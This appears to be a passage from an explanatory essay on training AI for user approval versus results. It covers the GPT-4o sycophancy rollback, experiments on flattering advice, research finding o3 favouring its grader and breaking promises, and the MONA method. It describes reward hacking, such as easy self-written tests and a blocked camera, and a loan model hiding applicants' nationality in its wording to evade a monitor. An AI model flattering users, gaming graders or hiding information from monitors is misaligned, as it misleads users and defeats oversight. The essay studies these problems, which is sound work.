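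Some invented numbers show how approval can affect results. One AI adds 10 points to a task whenever people use it, but they dislike it and use it on only 40% of tasks. Another adds 6 points, and people use it on 90% of tasks. Averaged over all tasks, they add

0.4 × 10 = 4 points and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points.

The weaker AI contributes 35% more. The stronger one would catch up if people used it on 54% of tasks.

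This is still an argument about results, because approval counts only if it leads people to use the AI. Developers could also get people to use the stronger AI more without changing how it behaves, for instance by explaining it better. If an employer made everyone use the stronger AI for everything, it would add the full 10 points.

The calculation also assumes that the AI helps equally on every task. If it doesn't, low use can mean that people have learned when the AI is worth using. Suppose the stronger AI would add 15 points on 40% of tasks and about 6.7 on the rest, for an average of 10. If people used it only on that 40%, it would add an average of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points per task, more than the popular one.

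Using an AI more is good only if the AI helps. An AI that lowers the score by 2 points each time does more damage if people like it enough to use it on 90% of tasks than if they use it on 40%.

### Flattery by language models

Developers already train language models partly on what people like. If users give better ratings to replies that agree with them, reinforcement learning will favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy".

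OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, for this reason in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

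The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company made several changes at once, it couldn't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval is a poor way to find faults in a model that has learned to please users.

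Experiments on advice show why users' reactions can mislead. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments on how flattery affects people, and they added a third when the paper appeared in *Science* (2026). They also gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

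In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on seven-point scales, with the flattering version.

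| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, adviser described as AI or human (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

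People rated flattering advice higher and trusted it more, even though it made them less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues had people write a message to the other person in an imagined conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery. Whether people thought the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to these effects on judgement.

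The experiments had no neutral adviser, so some of the gap may come from the critical version making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, and the critical version condemned people whatever they had done, so some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. The harm is clearer in the imagined conflicts, where independent readers had blamed the poster. Even there, the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

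People modestly preferred the flattering replies, by about half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. But reinforcement learning can turn a small, consistent preference into a strong tendency, because each round of training makes the slightly better-rated kind of reply more common.

A Hanabi partner trained for approval can't pay compliments, but it might learn to please people by avoiding useful discards that look like mistakes. In the target game, an AI teammate might leave easy targets for the person even when it was better placed to catch them. Losing a few points may not matter in a game played for fun, but a similar drop in performance could matter if the team were handling an emergency.

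### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

Replacing users' ratings with an automatic score doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may learn to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model did what users and developers wanted or what it believed its grader would reward. The tests used versions of o3, an OpenAI language model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

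A model that serves the user and one that serves the grader behave the same way as long as the user and the grader have the same preferences. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred programs with double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

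If R is the share of programs written with double quotation marks, the test compares

R(grader prefers double, users single) − R(grader prefers single, users double).

If the first copy used double marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the difference would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The difference would be negative if the model followed users instead. The researchers converted the shares to log-odds so that results near 0% or 100% would not hide a strong preference.

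Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly favored the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Its preferences between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, but the researchers found a similar pattern with honesty. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The documents for this task described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, rather than between the grader and users. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

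The late version broke promises about as often before reading the documents as after, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it had reason to think the grader wanted honesty. Someone who tested it only in that situation would have thought it trustworthy.

These findings cover only coding, and safety training might have changed them. Still, they weaken the idea that developers can avoid the problems of training for approval by rewarding results instead. An automated grader may check only whether a program passes certain tests, and a model can learn to pass them at the user's expense.

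### Results that people cannot follow or correct

An agent can safely play moves that nobody understands if its score measures exactly what people want, as it does in Go. Few tasks outside games have such a score. When an AI does something baffling, it may have found a better method or a flaw in its scoring, and a person who can't follow its actions won't know which it is or when to step in.

Farquhar and colleagues created an example with simulated loan applications. A language model first had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. In the data they set up, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

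After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than should have been possible without access to the applicant's nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten application, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully, and then used the difference to decide. A person checking the rewritten application for forbidden words would not have detected this.

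### Approving each step before its outcome is known

Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent such strategies. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

reward for this step + expected reward from later steps.

MONA replaces the second part:

reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be later, without seeing its results. The agent can therefore still learn to plan, as long as the overseer can understand why each step would help.

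In the loan test, a slanted description led to more reward only at the next step, when the model made its decision. MONA didn't count that later reward towards the description, so training didn't reward the model for slanting it. This worked even if the overseer didn't notice or anticipate the slant.

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA on two other tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed those tests. In the other, a simulated agent had to push one block into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected the block in the hole, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view and push in a second block for another point.

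| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and a program | Very easy tests and poor programs that passed them | Less reward in training, but better programs when judged by separate tests |
| Assessing loans | Decisions based on hidden nationality | A lower score, about the best possible without nationality |
| Pushing a block | A blocked camera and two points | One block in the hole, as intended |

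MONA received less of the reward the researchers could measure, but it did the intended task better in the programming test. The loan model lost only the points that came from using forbidden information.

An agent trained for approval can also miss useful plans if the overseer can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would find AlphaGo's 37th move difficult or impossible to learn, because its purpose surprised even experts. Unreliable approval is another problem. In the block-pushing task, an agent that considered only the next reward no longer performed well when the researchers made the approval very unreliable. Letting it look a few steps ahead helped, but letting it look too far ahead brought back the camera trick.

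MONA can't prevent flattery, because a flattering reply can win approval in a single step. The agent could also mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought better monitoring would be enough for those systems, and developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

In MONA, the overseer approves a step based on whether they think it will help with the task, regardless of whether they like the agent. These experiments used automated scores in place of the overseer's judgments, so the results don't show whether people would endorse the right steps or enjoy working with the agent.

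A company can also limit what an AI may do to finish a task. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models, meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

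Such a rule keeps people in control, even when the result is worse. But it would have prevented the easy tests in the programming task only if someone had thought to forbid them. The loan model did break a rule, and the monitor did not detect it.

### Combining approval and results

Developers could maximise the team score but require a minimum level of predictability. Unlike a penalty, this minimum can't be offset by extra points. Suppose the team scores 20 points when the person predicts the AI partner correctly, which happens 70% of the time, and 4 points otherwise. The team would average 15.2 points a round. A minimum of 75% would still rule this partner out in favour of one that meets it and averages 9.7 points.

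A floor on how well users can predict the agent may be sensible if a wrong prediction could injure someone, but the 4 points for a clash should already account for any ordinary loss. A floor also assumes that developers can measure how well the actual user predicts the agent. A beginner might fail to reach 75% with a partner they would learn to predict after ten games. A partner that passes can still be bad, like the assistants that reliably ignored their users' wishes.

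Another option is to ask people for their approval after they have seen the outcome. A Hanabi player who objected to a discard might change their mind after the hint token it restored won the game. Farquhar and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate an AI's action. This could help with advice if the simulation showed, for example, that a friend was still waiting for an apology.

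Judging moves by their outcomes can correct an evaluator who underrates a good move, but it assumes that people see the important consequences and know what caused them. In Hanabi, a good hint can be followed by a bad draw. Judging by outcomes can also reward a move that worked for a bad reason, which brings back strategies that MONA is designed to prevent. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model make the decision, and approved each rewritten application according to how well that decision turned out. The model writing the applications again learned to hide nationality in their tone, because this led the other model to the "correct" answer.

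Developers can also let users decide how their AI partner should behave. In the Overcooked experiment, most people chose the partner they could control. Such controls are useful when people's tastes differ. OpenAI made a similar point after the GPT-4o update, writing that "a single default can't capture every preference".

But controls work only if people know what they want and the available settings cover it. The controls also need limits. When McDonald and Gonzalez chose settings at random, they left out the combination that discouraged both of the agent's jobs, because it could have made the agent useless as a partner. A setting for how much an adviser agrees with its user is a more serious problem, because the people who most need to hear that they are wrong may turn it up, and the person they owe an apology has no control over it.

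Developers might instead give approval and results different weights in different situations, and train for

w × results + (1 − w) × approval.

The weight on results, w, could be low for a party game and high for a medical assistant. The weights mean little unless developers can put points and ratings on a common scale. Higher stakes also don't necessarily justify a higher w. If the measure of results is flawed, raising w makes the agent exploit the flaw more. A medical team may be better off with a system whose steps a doctor can endorse in advance, even if another system scores higher on a test.

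Experts are good at noticing when something is unusual, but their approval doesn't always predict results. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that ordinary users' reactions had not revealed. The Go experts, however, misjudged AlphaGo's move at first, and the Hanabi experts' dislike of Other-Play wasn't reflected in the team scores. Developers should check how well experts' judgements predict results before training an agent to satisfy them.
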